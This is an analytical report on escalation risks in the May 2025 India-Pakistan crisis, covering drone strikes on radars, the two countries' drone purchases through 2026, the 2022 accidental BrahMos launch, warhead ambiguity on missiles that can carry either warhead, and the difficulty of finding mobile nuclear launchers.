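*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study by the British think tank BASIC, uses 30 interviews to examine how experts and former officials on both sides saw the crisis. McClafferty separates deliberate escalation from "inadvertent" escalation, in which a government acts on purpose but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a line. Threats cannot prevent inadvertent escalation, because nobody intends it. She recommends clearer red lines and better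 mutual understanding instead.

India's strikes of 8 May only partly fit the inadvertent category, because the Pakistani public, not the country's leaders, misread them. Public anger may have pushed the leaders towards a larger attack, or it may have suited leaders who had already decided on one. A private message from India to Pakistan's generals would not have corrected the public's mistake.

### How a radar strike prepares an air strike

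A drone attack on a radar can be a small step that makes the next, larger one easier. When a Harpy loitering munition is circling, the radar's crew can keep transmitting and risk being hit, or switch the radar off and lose their view of the airspace. Either choice helps an attacker who wants to send aircraft or missiles through the area.

The horizon formula shows how much one radar can matter. If radars on 20-metre masts stand 60 kilometres apart along a border, each can detect a missile flying at 15 metres from up to 34 kilometres away, so their coverage just overlaps. If one radar stops transmitting, a gap 52 kilometres wide opens between its neighbours' coverage. A jet at an altitude of nine kilometres would still be above both neighbours' horizons, so the gap mainly helps low-flying cruise missiles. Real networks overlap more than this, and crews can move some radars to fill a gap, but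 this takes time.

Clary sees this effect in May 2025. Each successful strike on a radar made Pakistan slightly less able to threaten Indian aircraft and India's air force more able to punish Pakistan later. Pakistani crews may also have transmitted less to avoid attack. When India struck the air bases on 10 May, it reportedly sent decoys and radar-homing drones along with its missiles, and Pakistan's defences did much worse than on 7 May.

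Nobody outside the two armed forces knows how much the earlier radar strikes helped India's cruise missiles get through on 10 May, and the missiles might have got through without them. A Harop's warhead is too small for its damage to show reliably in satellite images, so Clary could not confirm India's claims. He also found no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace, even on the last day, which suggests that Indian commanders still took Pakistan's air defences seriously.

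The strikes were still hard to treat as one-for-one exchanges. Pakistan's drones did almost no visible damage on 8 and 9 May and left India's defences about as strong as before. By contrast, Pakistan would have to go without a destroyed radar until it could replace it. Several "proportionate" Indian strikes on radars could leave Pakistan open to a major air attack, whether or not India was planning one. A Pakistani commander who saw the defences weakening would have had a reason to fire his missiles before India could destroy them on the ground.

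Pakistan's drone raids also gave India a justification for escalating to strikes on air bases, even though the raids had largely failed. India's head of air operations said that after the "relentless attacks" its leaders had decided to strike "where it would hurt".

### The case for drones as a safe step

The opposite view is that drones make a crisis easier to control, because a government that loses a drone feels less need for revenge than one that loses a pilot. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this idea with 28 people who had military experience.

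He randomly divided the players into seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell. In the scenario, the United States was supporting a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile then shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

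None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of the three strike recommendations coming from exactly those three teams would have been one in 35. One member of a drone team joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an army colonel on a team that had lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off". The drone teams still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force, because they worried that doing nothing would invite another shootdown.

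Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

Real cases also suggest that states respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that there had been "nobody in the drone".

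Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, extends the research with further wargames, surveys and historical cases. The MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his conclusion that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". He does not claim that drones prevent war, and he describes a moral hazard in which leaders who regard them as cheap may use force more often. In another of his wargames, players who expected little retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

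### Does May 2025 fit the experiments?

The conflict fits the narrow finding about lost drones. Pakistan claimed to have shot down 77 Indian drones by 9 May, and India shot down many Pakistani ones. Neither government seems to have retaliated for the loss of its drones.

The drone in Lin-Greenberg's wargame was unarmed and flying over a friendly country, whereas the drones of May 2025 were attacking the other country's territory. India retaliated for the drones Pakistan sent, regardless of how many it had shot down. The absence of a crew makes the loss of a drone less provocative to the country that sent it, but does not protect the people under attack. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if losses keep mounting. His players were all from the American military, and the game had no civilian leaders, angry public or live opponent.

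India had also just lost at least one crewed jet, probably more, although it says that all its pilots survived. Two of the three wargame teams that lost a crew wanted to strike Katunian military facilities to weaken Katunia's air defences. India struck radars, the same kind of target, the day after losing its jets. Clary notes that suppressing air defences would have been especially attractive to an air force that had lost aircraft. The jet losses may therefore have been as much a reason for the strikes as the drone raid, which was the official reason.

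Secrecy also had a different effect in the real conflict. Lin-Greenberg argues that governments can avoid retaliating for a lost drone because it is easier to disavow than a captured pilot. But Pakistan disavowed its attack, which made India's response look unprovoked.

Whether drones made the crisis safer depends on what Pakistan would have done without them. If it would have fired ballistic missiles on the night of 7 May, the drones delayed a worse step by two days and gave diplomats time to work. If it would have stopped after shooting down the jets, the drones prolonged a conflict that might have ended. No public evidence settles this. Drones gave both governments lower-level options, but two nights of drone attacks satisfied neither government, and each then moved to heavier weapons.

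### The drone buildup to December 2026

Pakistan's largest reported order is for 100,000 Turkish FPV drones called MERKÜT. The manufacturer, Pasifik Teknoloji, announced a framework agreement in May 2026 through KAP, Turkey's public disclosure platform, but did not name Pakistan as the buyer until November. Savunma Günlüğü's *Pasifik Teknoloji'den Pakistan'a Stratejik İHA Ortaklığı ve Teknoloji Aktarımı* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year contract with NRTC, a Pakistani state-linked electronics firm, on 18 September, after field tests and pilot training. The deal covers local assembly and production. Delivered evenly over three years, the order would come to about 90 drones a day.

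Turkey is to supply Pakistan with 100,000 MERKÜT FPV drones, but their range is short. According to Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026), a MERKÜT can fly up to eight kilometres and stay up for 20 to 30 minutes. It carries 1,000 steel balls and is dangerous to people up to 20 metres away. From Pakistani soil, it could not reach Amritsar, which is more than 20 kilometres from the border, but it could reach soldiers and villages near the Line of Control, where the fighting in May 2025 was deadliest. Clary estimates that firing there killed more than 50 people, possibly most of those who died in the conflict. Cheap FPV drones could kill more people there while both governments still regarded the fighting as routine.

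A drone's short range also matters less if someone carries it close to its target. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to damage bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

The same Turkish contract includes 500 DELİ loitering munitions, 35 unmanned helicopters and 250 ground robots. Pakistan also signed a memorandum in September with the American drone maker Powerus, according to Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026). The company did not disclose the value of the order.

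India is buying fewer drones with much longer ranges. Its more important recent purchases and plans are these:

| Weapon | Number | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagastra-1R loitering munition | 450 | Short | In service by October 2026 |
| Agniveg jet-powered attack drone | 100 | 180 km | Delivered by June 2026 |
| One-way attack drones from Tata and Nibe | 840 | Over 100 km | Ordered in August 2026 |
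| Long-Range Loiter Munition | Not announced | 1,000 km | Army seeking a supplier in July 2026 |

India placed an emergency order for the Nagastra drones after the May 2025 conflict (Rana, 2026, *Army inducts 450 desi kamikaze drones in largest single batch yet*). The Week's *Peacekeeper-Agniveg* (2026) lists command centres and air-defence batteries among the Agniveg's intended targets. It adds that in trials the drones typically landed within five metres of their aim points despite heavy jamming.

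The 840 drones ordered in August will equip new army formations, according to Rana (2026), in *Army inks Rs. 1,577 crore deals for long-range suicide drones*. Business Today's *Indian Army signs ₹1,577 crore drone contracts With Tata, Nibe* (2026) says their targets will include artillery deep across the border. The drones cost roughly $200,000 each under the contracts, so India could buy more than 20 for the price of one BrahMos missile. A larger order may follow, as an industry body expected in June that India would spend $2 billion on drones, according to The Express Tribune's *India set for $2-billion drone order in biggest buy, industry body says* (2026).

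AI features most clearly in a weapon that India does not yet have, the 1,000-kilometre drone. The Week's *Indian Army on the hunt for its next big AI-powered weapon* (2026) reports that the army wants it to work without satellite navigation and to have "AI-enabled targeting". That phrase could mean anything from comparing the ground below with a stored map, which would only help the drone find its coordinates, to picking out a launcher that nobody had located beforehand. The second would leave a far more serious decision to the drone. Indian developers also want long-range drones to cooperate as swarms, but buying hundreds of drones does not provide the software they would need to do so.

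India's purchases would make the radar attacks of May 2025 easier to repeat on a larger scale. With several hundred drones able to reach air-defence batteries 100 kilometres or more inside Pakistan, the Indian army could attack many of those batteries on the first night without risking a pilot. Pakistan would have to decide whether it was facing a limited reprisal or the start of a major air campaign.

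### What more autonomy would change

Because drones are slow, a government could in principle launch them and then change its mind. The Yiha-III cruises at no more than 102 kilometres an hour, so it needs about an hour to reach a target 100 kilometres away. India's planned long-range drone would take two and a half hours to fly 1,000 kilometres at 400 kilometres an hour. Leaders could spend that time negotiating, whereas a ballistic missile would land within minutes.

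Recall depends on a working radio link, however, and each side expects the other to jam it. A drone that can complete its attack after losing contact is harder for both the enemy and its owner to stop. Engineers could make the drone abort unless it regularly received a signal to continue, but the enemy could then defeat every drone by jamming that signal, so armies have little reason to accept such a safeguard. If the two governments agreed a ceasefire with long-range drones already in the air, explosions could continue for more than two hours. Each side would have to judge whether the drones responsible had been launched before the ceasefire or in violation of it.

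Autonomy would also remove some of the evidence about who sent a drone. Receivers can sometimes trace a pilot's radio link to its source, but an autonomous drone may send no such signal. Wreckage is better evidence of who made a drone than of who sent it. In May 2025 India publicly named the Turkish-made Songar as the drone used in a raid, but Pakistan still denied the raid.

Armed groups make it harder to tell who sent a drone. RSIS's *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones’ Diffusion into Pakistan’s Threat Landscape* cites police data showing more than 100 militant drone strikes in Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province in the first half of 2026. If a drone killed Indian soldiers near the Line of Control, the sender could be Pakistan's army, a group acting with its help or a group acting alone. Once Pakistan has tens of thousands of MERKÜTs, militants may steal or buy some of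 them. Wreckage from one of these drones would suggest an army attack even if the army wasn't involved.

When every drone needs a pilot, an army can fly only as many at once as it has trained people and clear radio channels. Pre-programmed drones remove that limit, and swarms would let a few operators direct hundreds. More drones also mean more chances of an error. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of hitting something its senders had not intended, a raid by ten would have about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake, and a raid by 300 would have about a 95% chance. Errors in shared software would not be independent, so a raid might go entirely as planned, or dozens of drones might make the same mistake.

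Software could also limit drones by confining them to a set area, capping the number of attacks or making them destroy themselves after a fixed time. These limits can fail if the list of places to avoid is incomplete or wrong, or if the drone malfunctions. If a stray Indian munition came down on the Kirana Hills, as General Chauhan has suggested, no such limit prevented it.

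## Missiles whose warhead cannot be known in flight

A government attacked by small drones can be fairly sure that they are not nuclear, but it has less reason to be sure about missiles. The largest Pakistani drone found in India after the May 2025 conflict had a warhead perhaps a tenth the size of that of India's BrahMos cruise missile. Some analysts think a BrahMos could carry a small nuclear warhead, and a crew tracking the missile on radar cannot tell whether it is carrying one.

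### What radar leaves out

Radar echoes from a missile's outer skin show its position, speed and course, and their strength gives some idea of its size and shape. The warhead is inside, so replacing a conventional warhead with a nuclear one of the same weight changes none of these measurements. A heavier warhead would shorten a ballistic missile's range, but the defender does not know the intended range. A cruise missile's engine and autopilot keep it at its planned speed and height whatever it carries. Nuclear material emits radiation, but a detector would have to be very close to pick it up.

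A useful alarm raises the defender's estimate of the odds of an attack, as in the earlier calculation for false alarms. But the radar track of a dual-capable missile is equally likely with either warhead, so it doesn't change his estimate of the odds that the warhead is nuclear. He has to judge that from the circumstances.

| Clue | What it may suggest | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launch site | A base with only conventional missiles suggests a conventional warhead | Launchers move, and radar may first detect the missile far from its launcher |
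| Number | A single missile is a strange way to begin a nuclear war | Pakistan's doctrine includes small nuclear strikes, and a large conventional salvo could hide one nuclear missile |
| Target | A course towards a runway suggests a limited strike | A cruise missile can turn, and the runway may be next to a command post |
| Political context | In peacetime, an accident is likelier than an attack | In a crisis, both sides already expect the worst |

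As Kristensen and Korda point out, a country that destroys dual-capable missiles in a conventional war may also be destroying part of the enemy's nuclear force. The enemy may then see the attack as the start of a counterforce strike. India and Pakistan both field such missiles and are thought to be developing more.

### Is the BrahMos a nuclear weapon?

India officially treats the BrahMos, which it developed with Russia, as a conventional weapon, and most outside specialists agree. Korda, writing for FAS, notes that US Air Force intelligence lists the missile as conventional, and he finds no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and Korda's *Indian nuclear forces* omits it from its 2024 table of India's nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *Twenty-Five Years of Overt Nuclear India* describes the sources that call it nuclear-capable as "not authoritative".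 By contrast, Basrur's *The Challenge of Nuclear Modernization* calls the missile officially conventional but capable of carrying nuclear warheads.

Brigadier Kazmi, an adviser to Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, argues the Pakistani case in an article for the Islamabad think tank CISS. The BrahMos missile carries 200 to 300 kilograms, which he considers enough for a compact Indian nuclear warhead. He says India has assigned at least 42 Su-30MKI fighters, modified to carry the air-launched version, to the Strategic Forces Command, which manages its nuclear weapons. He also cites a Reuters report of a $2.36 billion naval order for "nuclear capable" BrahMos missiles, though it is unclear whether that phrase came from the Indian defence ministry or from Reuters.

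The payload argument shows at most that a nuclear BrahMos is possible, and it depends on the weight of India's warheads, which India keeps secret. Kazmi's upper estimate of the warhead's yield, about 100 kilotons, is far above the 40 kilotons that Kristensen and Korda think India may have reached. The aircraft are better evidence. If the nuclear command controls them, Pakistan has good reason to wonder what they would carry. But they could carry conventional missiles, and Kristensen and Korda list the Su-30MKI only as an aircraft that might have a secondary nuclear role.

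Public evidence indicates that the BrahMos is probably a conventional missile, but the danger remains because Pakistan may act on what it believes. In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell*, O'Donnell says Pakistan thinks some BrahMos missiles may belong to India's nuclear forces. He also says Indian planners seem to consider the missile suitable for conventional counterforce strikes. A Pakistani commander who expects to lose nuclear launchers to a BrahMos has a reason to use them early, whether the missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional.

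### The accidental launch of 9 March 2022

Pakistan has had to assess a single incoming BrahMos missile in peacetime. An Indian Air Force unit launched it by accident during an inspection, and the Pakistani military published the missile's radar track the next day. FAS gives the times of the incident.

| Pakistan time | Seconds since detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:43:43 pm | 0 | Radar detects a fast object near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying south-west |
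| Not given | Not given | After 70 to 80 km, the object turns north-west |
| 6:46:45 pm | 182 | It crosses the border |
| 6:50:29 pm | 406 | It crashes near Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan |

The missile damaged property but injured nobody. According to The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022), the Pakistani newspaper Dawn first reported that a private aircraft had crashed and that its only occupant was safe. The Pakistani military, which by then had the wreckage to examine, identified the object as a supersonic missile and said it was "certainly unarmed".

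Pakistani officers called their response "perfect", but the published track may show the wrong launch site. Indian officials said the missile took off near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from Sirsa. Korda finds this more likely because India has a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If he is right, the missile had been flying for about three and a half minutes before the track begins. Pakistan's figures are also hard to reconcile. The air force put the missile's speed at between Mach 2.5 and Mach 3, but it covered 124 kilometres in 224 seconds, an average of about 550 metres per second, which is less than Mach 2. It may have slowed down as it ran out of fuel.

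The missile's course did not make its purpose clear either. Pakistani officers thought it had been heading for an Indian firing range in Rajasthan before it turned. Indian defence sources said it was following the path it would have taken in a war, and that "certain factors" had kept any target out of danger. Korda suggests the crew had loaded a wartime route without a final target. India apparently could not have stopped the missile after launch, since the BrahMos does not seem to have a self-destruct mechanism.

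India made no public statement for two days, and Pakistani officials said it did not use the military hotline. During that time, Indian embassy officials in Washington dismissed Pakistan's account as a fabrication, a US congressional staffer told The Caravan. On 11 March India's defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction". Officials later blamed human error instead, which Korda considers plausible but also convenient. India had just agreed to sell the missile to the Philippines for about $375 million, and human error would worry a buyer less than a fault in the missile.

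### What the inquiry found

On 23 August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers. The official statement, quoted in Editorji's *Accidental firing of Brahmos missile*, said only that they had deviated from standard procedures. More detail came out when one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court.

According to the Economic Times, the air force told the court that its inquiry had examined 16 witnesses and blamed Sharma, along with a group captain and a squadron leader. The missiles were on a mobile launcher due to join a road convoy. Before it moved, someone should have unplugged the "combat connectors" that linked the missiles to the launcher's junction box, but no one did. According to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), the air force said that the combat crew knew the connectors were still plugged in but failed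 to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act".

Sharma disputes his share of the blame. He was an engineering officer, and he says in his petition, reported by NDTV, that checking the connectors was not his job. He also alleges that an air commodore and the squadron leader overrode pop-up safety warnings and ignored a bright red notice about firing a live weapon. The air force replied that the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations, that the claims against him were baseless, and that Sharma had watched everything from inside the launcher. The case was still pending in March 2024, according to a Delhi High Court (2024) order, and the two sides still disagreed that October.

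If Sharma's allegation is true, the launcher's software gave adequate warnings and people clicked past them. They might have ignored a more intelligent warning too. A lock that physically prevented a launch during an inspection would have been more useful.

Some Pakistanis reject the whole explanation. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* quotes General Kidwai, the adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, as saying in September 2022 that "the launch was no accident". The article argues that India wanted to see how Pakistan would react and how quickly. Kazmi adds that the missile has too many safeguards to fire by mistake. Indian defence sources said that someone would have had to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes, which is hard to reconcile with an accident caused by a forgotten plug.

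Carelessness is still the better explanation. A deliberate test would not have required India to dismiss three officers, fight one of them in court and embarrass itself in front of missile buyers. The US State Department also said it had no indication of anything but an accident. But Kidwai's opinion matters even if he is wrong, because if he thinks India lied about the first accident, he is unlikely to believe India if it reports a second.

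Three officers broke the rules together and none of them reported it. Sameer Ali Khan, of the Islamabad think tank CASS, therefore doubts that India's "two-man rule", under which no individual can act alone, would protect nuclear missiles stored with their warheads attached. His warning is fair, but the incident involved an air force missile unit, and India's nuclear forces may follow stricter procedures.

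### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Almost all the evidence suggested that this was not an act of war. There was no crisis, India had fired only one missile, and it had hit nothing of military value. Senior Pakistani officers at first believed it was a test gone wrong. They said the air force had not tried to shoot it down because peacetime rules differ from wartime rules.

Pakistan did take precautions, which prepared it for another missile without committing it to an attack. Indian press reports cited by FAS say that Pakistan stopped all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert. The bases reportedly stayed on alert until 14 March.

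Pakistan would have seen the same missile very differently on the night after the 2019 Balakot air strike. Its crews would have expected an attack and might have had permission to fire, and strike aircraft would already have been armed. Pakistan would have taken India's two days of silence as an attempt to hide something, and a late claim of a malfunction as an excuse. The missile might also have killed people. The Caravan reports that India programs most of its BrahMos missiles with military, nuclear or political targets in Pakistan, in which case a stray one could hit a far more sensitive site than the field near Mian Channu.

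Korda thinks such an accident during the 2019 crisis could have pushed it into "a very dangerous phase". An Indian government lawyer told the court in March 2023 that even the peacetime accident could have led to "a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissals, so he had a reason to stress how serious the mistake was. In a crisis, a conventional reply would still have been much more likely than a nuclear one. When India fired such missiles deliberately in May 2025, Pakistan responded with conventional weapons.

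### The night of 9–10 May 2025

On the last night of the May 2025 conflict, both sides fired missiles whose warheads the other could not observe. The rough timeline below is based on Clary's Stimson Center paper and uses Pakistan time, which is half an hour behind India's.

| Pakistan time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soon after 11:30 pm | India intercepts something near Sirsa, about 130 km inside its territory; Indian press reports say it was a Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile |
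| After 1:10 am | High-speed missiles attack air bases in Indian Punjab, according to India |
| About 1:45 am | Pakistan's military spokesman accuses India of firing six missiles that fell on Indian soil |
| About 2:30 am | India strikes the Nur Khan air base, waking people in Islamabad |
| Later that night | India strikes other air bases and military sites |
| 7:30 am | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
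| By 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says that no meeting is scheduled |

India struck at least eleven sites. Its air force said it hit Nur Khan, Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur in the first wave, and then the air bases at Sargodha, Bholari and Jacobabad. India also attacked a command or drone site at Murid and radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. Commercial satellite images confirm damage at most of the air bases, but Clary knew of none that confirmed the strikes on Rafiqui or the three radar sites. Jeffrey Lewis judged that the damage would not have disabled the bases. Repairs to the cratered runway at Sargodha were visible by 11 May.

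Pakistan had never before used conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles against India. Its military later said it had fired the Fatah-I and Fatah-II, and the Indian Army said it recovered pieces of a Fatah-I and of an older missile, the Hatf-I. Pakistan claimed major damage at 15 air bases. A Fatah carries a warhead comparable to a BrahMos's, which should leave damage visible from space, but Clary found no clear sign of any. He concludes that many or all of the missiles either missed or were shot down.

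Indian crews faced the same uncertainty about the warheads as Pakistani crews did. India could more easily wait, because its doctrine reserves nuclear weapons for retaliation after an attack with weapons of mass destruction.

Nur Khan was the most sensitive target. The air base is in Rawalpindi's Chaklala military area, which also contains the offices of the Strategic Plans Division, over a kilometre from the base. A precision missile is accurate to well within that distance, but a radar crew would struggle to predict which of the two sites it will hit. From 50 kilometres away, two points a kilometre apart are separated by about one degree, and a cruise missile can turn by more than that in its last seconds. Pakistan could not establish that India had aimed at the air base until the missile had landed.

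The Indian air marshal who described the operation knew the location's significance and told reporters, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad". Clary does not regard the strike as an attack on Pakistan's nuclear command, because hitting something near the command is different from trying to hit it. It is not known whether Pakistan's leaders made that distinction that night.

Outsiders also had trouble interpreting Pakistan's preparations. CNN reported that American officials received "alarming intelligence" on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes. Clary suggests they may have seen Pakistan preparing conventional ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Either would have been alarming, but only the second would have been a step towards nuclear use.

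### "Only 30-45 seconds"

Nearly two months later, Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, gave the best-known description of that night. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) quotes him telling a Pakistani television channel that the military "had only 30-45 seconds" to judge whether the missile flying at Nur Khan might be nuclear. He said people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood it and started a nuclear war.

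Sanaullah is a politician who had an interest in presenting India's strike as reckless, and Pakistan has released no radar log or testimony from an air-defence officer to support his figure. The figure is physically plausible, since it is close to the 36 seconds of warning that a radar mast beside the target would give, though radar elsewhere could have given more.

His account also assumes that the military had to decide what the missile carried before it landed. No radar crew could have done that in 45 seconds, or even in 45 minutes. The military would have known from the explosion moments later, and one missile on Rawalpindi could not have destroyed all of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads. Waiting mainly endangered the people near the target, including some of those who would have to give the orders.

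Pakistan's commanders could also draw on recent experience, since wreckage suggests that India had already used BrahMos missiles on 7 May, and those had been conventional. Pakistan did not respond to the strike on Nur Khan with nuclear weapons. Its leaders may have been confident that the missile was conventional, or they may have been unsure and decided to wait. The warning may also not have reached them in time. The last possibility would be the least reassuring, because restraint would then have depended on slow communications, which both countries are trying to speed up.

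### What a classifier could add

AI could help in those seconds. A classifier could compare a missile's speed, height and turns with past flights and identify it as a BrahMos. AI could also estimate where the missile might land, narrowing the area as the flight went on. It could check whether the launch came from a known conventional base, although in 2022 a track beginning near Sirsa would have led it to the wrong launch site.

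None of this measures the warhead. Kazmi fears that AI will increase the risk of misclassification, and says India is reportedly exploring automated target recognition and in-flight retargeting for the BrahMos. Software that labels incoming missiles as nuclear or conventional would be fairly easy to build but very hard to trust, and there is no public evidence that either country has it.

The first problem would be the lack of nuclear examples in the training data, because neither country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at the other. A model trained only on real examples could label every missile "conventional" and score 100% in testing, but it would then mislabel a nuclear attack. Engineers could add simulated nuclear attacks, but these would be based on their guesses about how an enemy would behave.

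A confident label could also lead a commander to count the same evidence twice. Suppose he starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a missile is nuclear. He sees it heading for a nuclear command post and decides that this makes a nuclear warhead ten times as likely. The odds are now 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. His screen then shows the label "probable nuclear", which the software has based on the same course. If he treats the label as new evidence and multiplies by ten again, he reaches 100 to 99, or about 50%, although nobody has learned anything more about the missile. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

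Automation bias makes this mistake more likely, especially with 36 seconds to check the reasoning. A display that read "warhead unknown" would at least give the commander a reason to wait. A "conventional" label would usually lead to the same decision as no label. A "nuclear" label would matter most, but the software would have no real examples to base it on.

Software could also help a frightened commander, who will guess whether the warhead is nuclear with or without a computer. It could show him the likely impact area and the record that every earlier missile in the conflict had been conventional, without labelling the warhead or giving a probability that it is nuclear.

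### Would separate missile forces help?

Governments could make the warhead easier to infer by giving each type of missile only nuclear or only conventional warheads. A classifier that recognised the missile type would then provide evidence about the warhead. This would work only if the other side believed that the separation was genuine.

Pakistan says it has begun to separate its conventional missile forces from its nuclear ones. On 13 August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command. According to Kazmi's CISS article, the force has a command structure for using missiles in a conventional war that is separate from the nuclear chain of command. Kazmi advises the Strategic Plans Division, so his account is close to the official view.

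A separate force could reduce the risk that either Pakistani launches or Indian strikes are misread as nuclear escalation. If India knew that Fatah missiles belonged to the rocket force and never carried nuclear warheads, it would have less reason to fear a Fatah in flight. It could also attack Fatah launchers in a war without seeming to target Pakistan's nuclear weapons. But Indian radar cannot show which force a missile belongs to. India would need to see that the conventional and nuclear forces used different missiles, launchers and bases, and it would have to trust that Pakistan had not hidden a nuclear warhead among the conventional ones.

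Pakistan has given India some reasons for doubt. Kazmi says Pakistan has always been clear about which of its missiles are nuclear, but his article concludes that it should "maintain calibrated strategic ambiguity". The new command belongs to the army, and an army officer also heads the National Strategic Command. Even if the two organisations are formally separate, they may share officers, roads and radio networks.

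A dedicated force would also make conventional missile strikes easier to order. Pakistan fired an apparently limited number of ballistic missiles in May 2025. Such a force could fire many more on the first night of a conflict, and India would have to judge whether each one carried a nuclear warhead.

Some Indian analysts want an "Integrated Rocket Force" for the same purpose. Its effect would depend on which missiles India put in it. Kristensen and Korda note unconfirmed reports from 2023 that India might give conventional roles to some of its nuclear medium-range ballistic missiles. Kazmi describes a conventional Agni-V that would carry a 7,500-kilogram warhead to destroy bunkers. If India fired one of these missiles at Pakistan, a Pakistani radar crew could correctly identify it as an Agni and still wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack had begun.

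## Searching for mobile nuclear launchers

A false alarm about a nuclear attack is less dangerous if the government that receives it can wait before responding. Pakistan's leaders can wait if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack for Pakistan to retaliate. Strategists call such weapons survivable. Pakistan protects many of its land-based missiles by carrying them on large lorries, which crews can drive out of their garrisons and hide in a crisis.

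Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compared nuclear rivals to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, and the first to shoot will probably live, so both are tempted to draw. If each knew he would live long enough to fire back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first or need to react to every twitch. Schelling concluded that a country that does not intend to strike first should want its enemy's weapons, as well as its own, to be safe from attack.

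Surveillance that might find Pakistan's hidden launchers can destabilize a crisis even if it doesn't work, because Pakistan has to plan for the possibility that it does.

### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher, which then drives away at speed v. After a time T it can be anywhere within a distance vT of where it started, so the area to search is

A = π(vT)²

The table applies the formula to a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

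| Time since the last sighting | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,000 km² |
| 8 hours | 320 km | 320,000 km² |
| 24 hours | 960 km | 2.9 million km², more than three times the size of Pakistan |

When the time since a launcher was last seen doubles, the area it could be in quadruples, so frequent satellite passes are more useful than sharp pictures for following it. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang describe a commercial fleet of about 150 small satellites that photographs the same places daily. Daily pictures might show that vehicles have left a garrison, but by then they could be almost anywhere in the country.

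The launcher also keeps moving while analysts study the picture. If they took 90 minutes to spot it, it could by then be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. Software that spotted it in five minutes would cut that area to about 35 square kilometres. If a missile then took another five minutes to arrive, the area would grow to about 140 square kilometres. Faster image analysis is probably the most useful thing AI could add to the search, but it cannot help between passes, when there is no new picture to analyse.

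### Roads, cloud and decoys

The circle overstates the area to search because a heavy launcher has to keep mostly to roads and bridges that can bear its weight. If winding roads make every journey 30% longer than a straight line, the area shrinks by about 40%, and most of what remains is open country that the launcher can't reach. Mountainous areas have even fewer roads to check, but the mountains also block the view.

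In other ways, the formula makes the search look easier than it is. It assumes that a satellite passing over the launcher will detect it, but the crew can park in a tunnel or a warehouse. Cloud can also block the view. If satellites pass every two hours and cloud blocks three passes in a row, usable images are eight hours apart, and the area to search is sixteen times as large as it would be after two hours. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, which removes some of this protection. A drone could in principle watch one road for hours, but it would have to survive over defended territory.

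Decoys are cheap to build because a launcher is little more than a specialised lorry. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew nearly 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Coalition crews believed they had destroyed about 80. According to Clary and Narang, they probably destroyed none, and had hit decoys and ordinary vehicles such as fuel tankers. India has had decades to study where Pakistan might hide its launchers, whereas the coalition had not identified Iraq's hiding places before the war. But Clary and Narang did not see an enormous gap between American surveillance in 1991 and Indian surveillance at the time they wrote.

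Image-recognition software would also have to tell launchers from similar vehicles. Suppose that an area of 1,260 square kilometres contains one launcher and 2,000 other large vehicles, and that a classifier identifies both kinds correctly 99% of the time. It will probably flag the launcher, along with about 20 of the other vehicles. After two hours the search area would be 16 times larger, and with the same density of traffic there would be about 320 false alarms. Software that tracked vehicles between images could rule out many of these, but only if the images were frequent enough.

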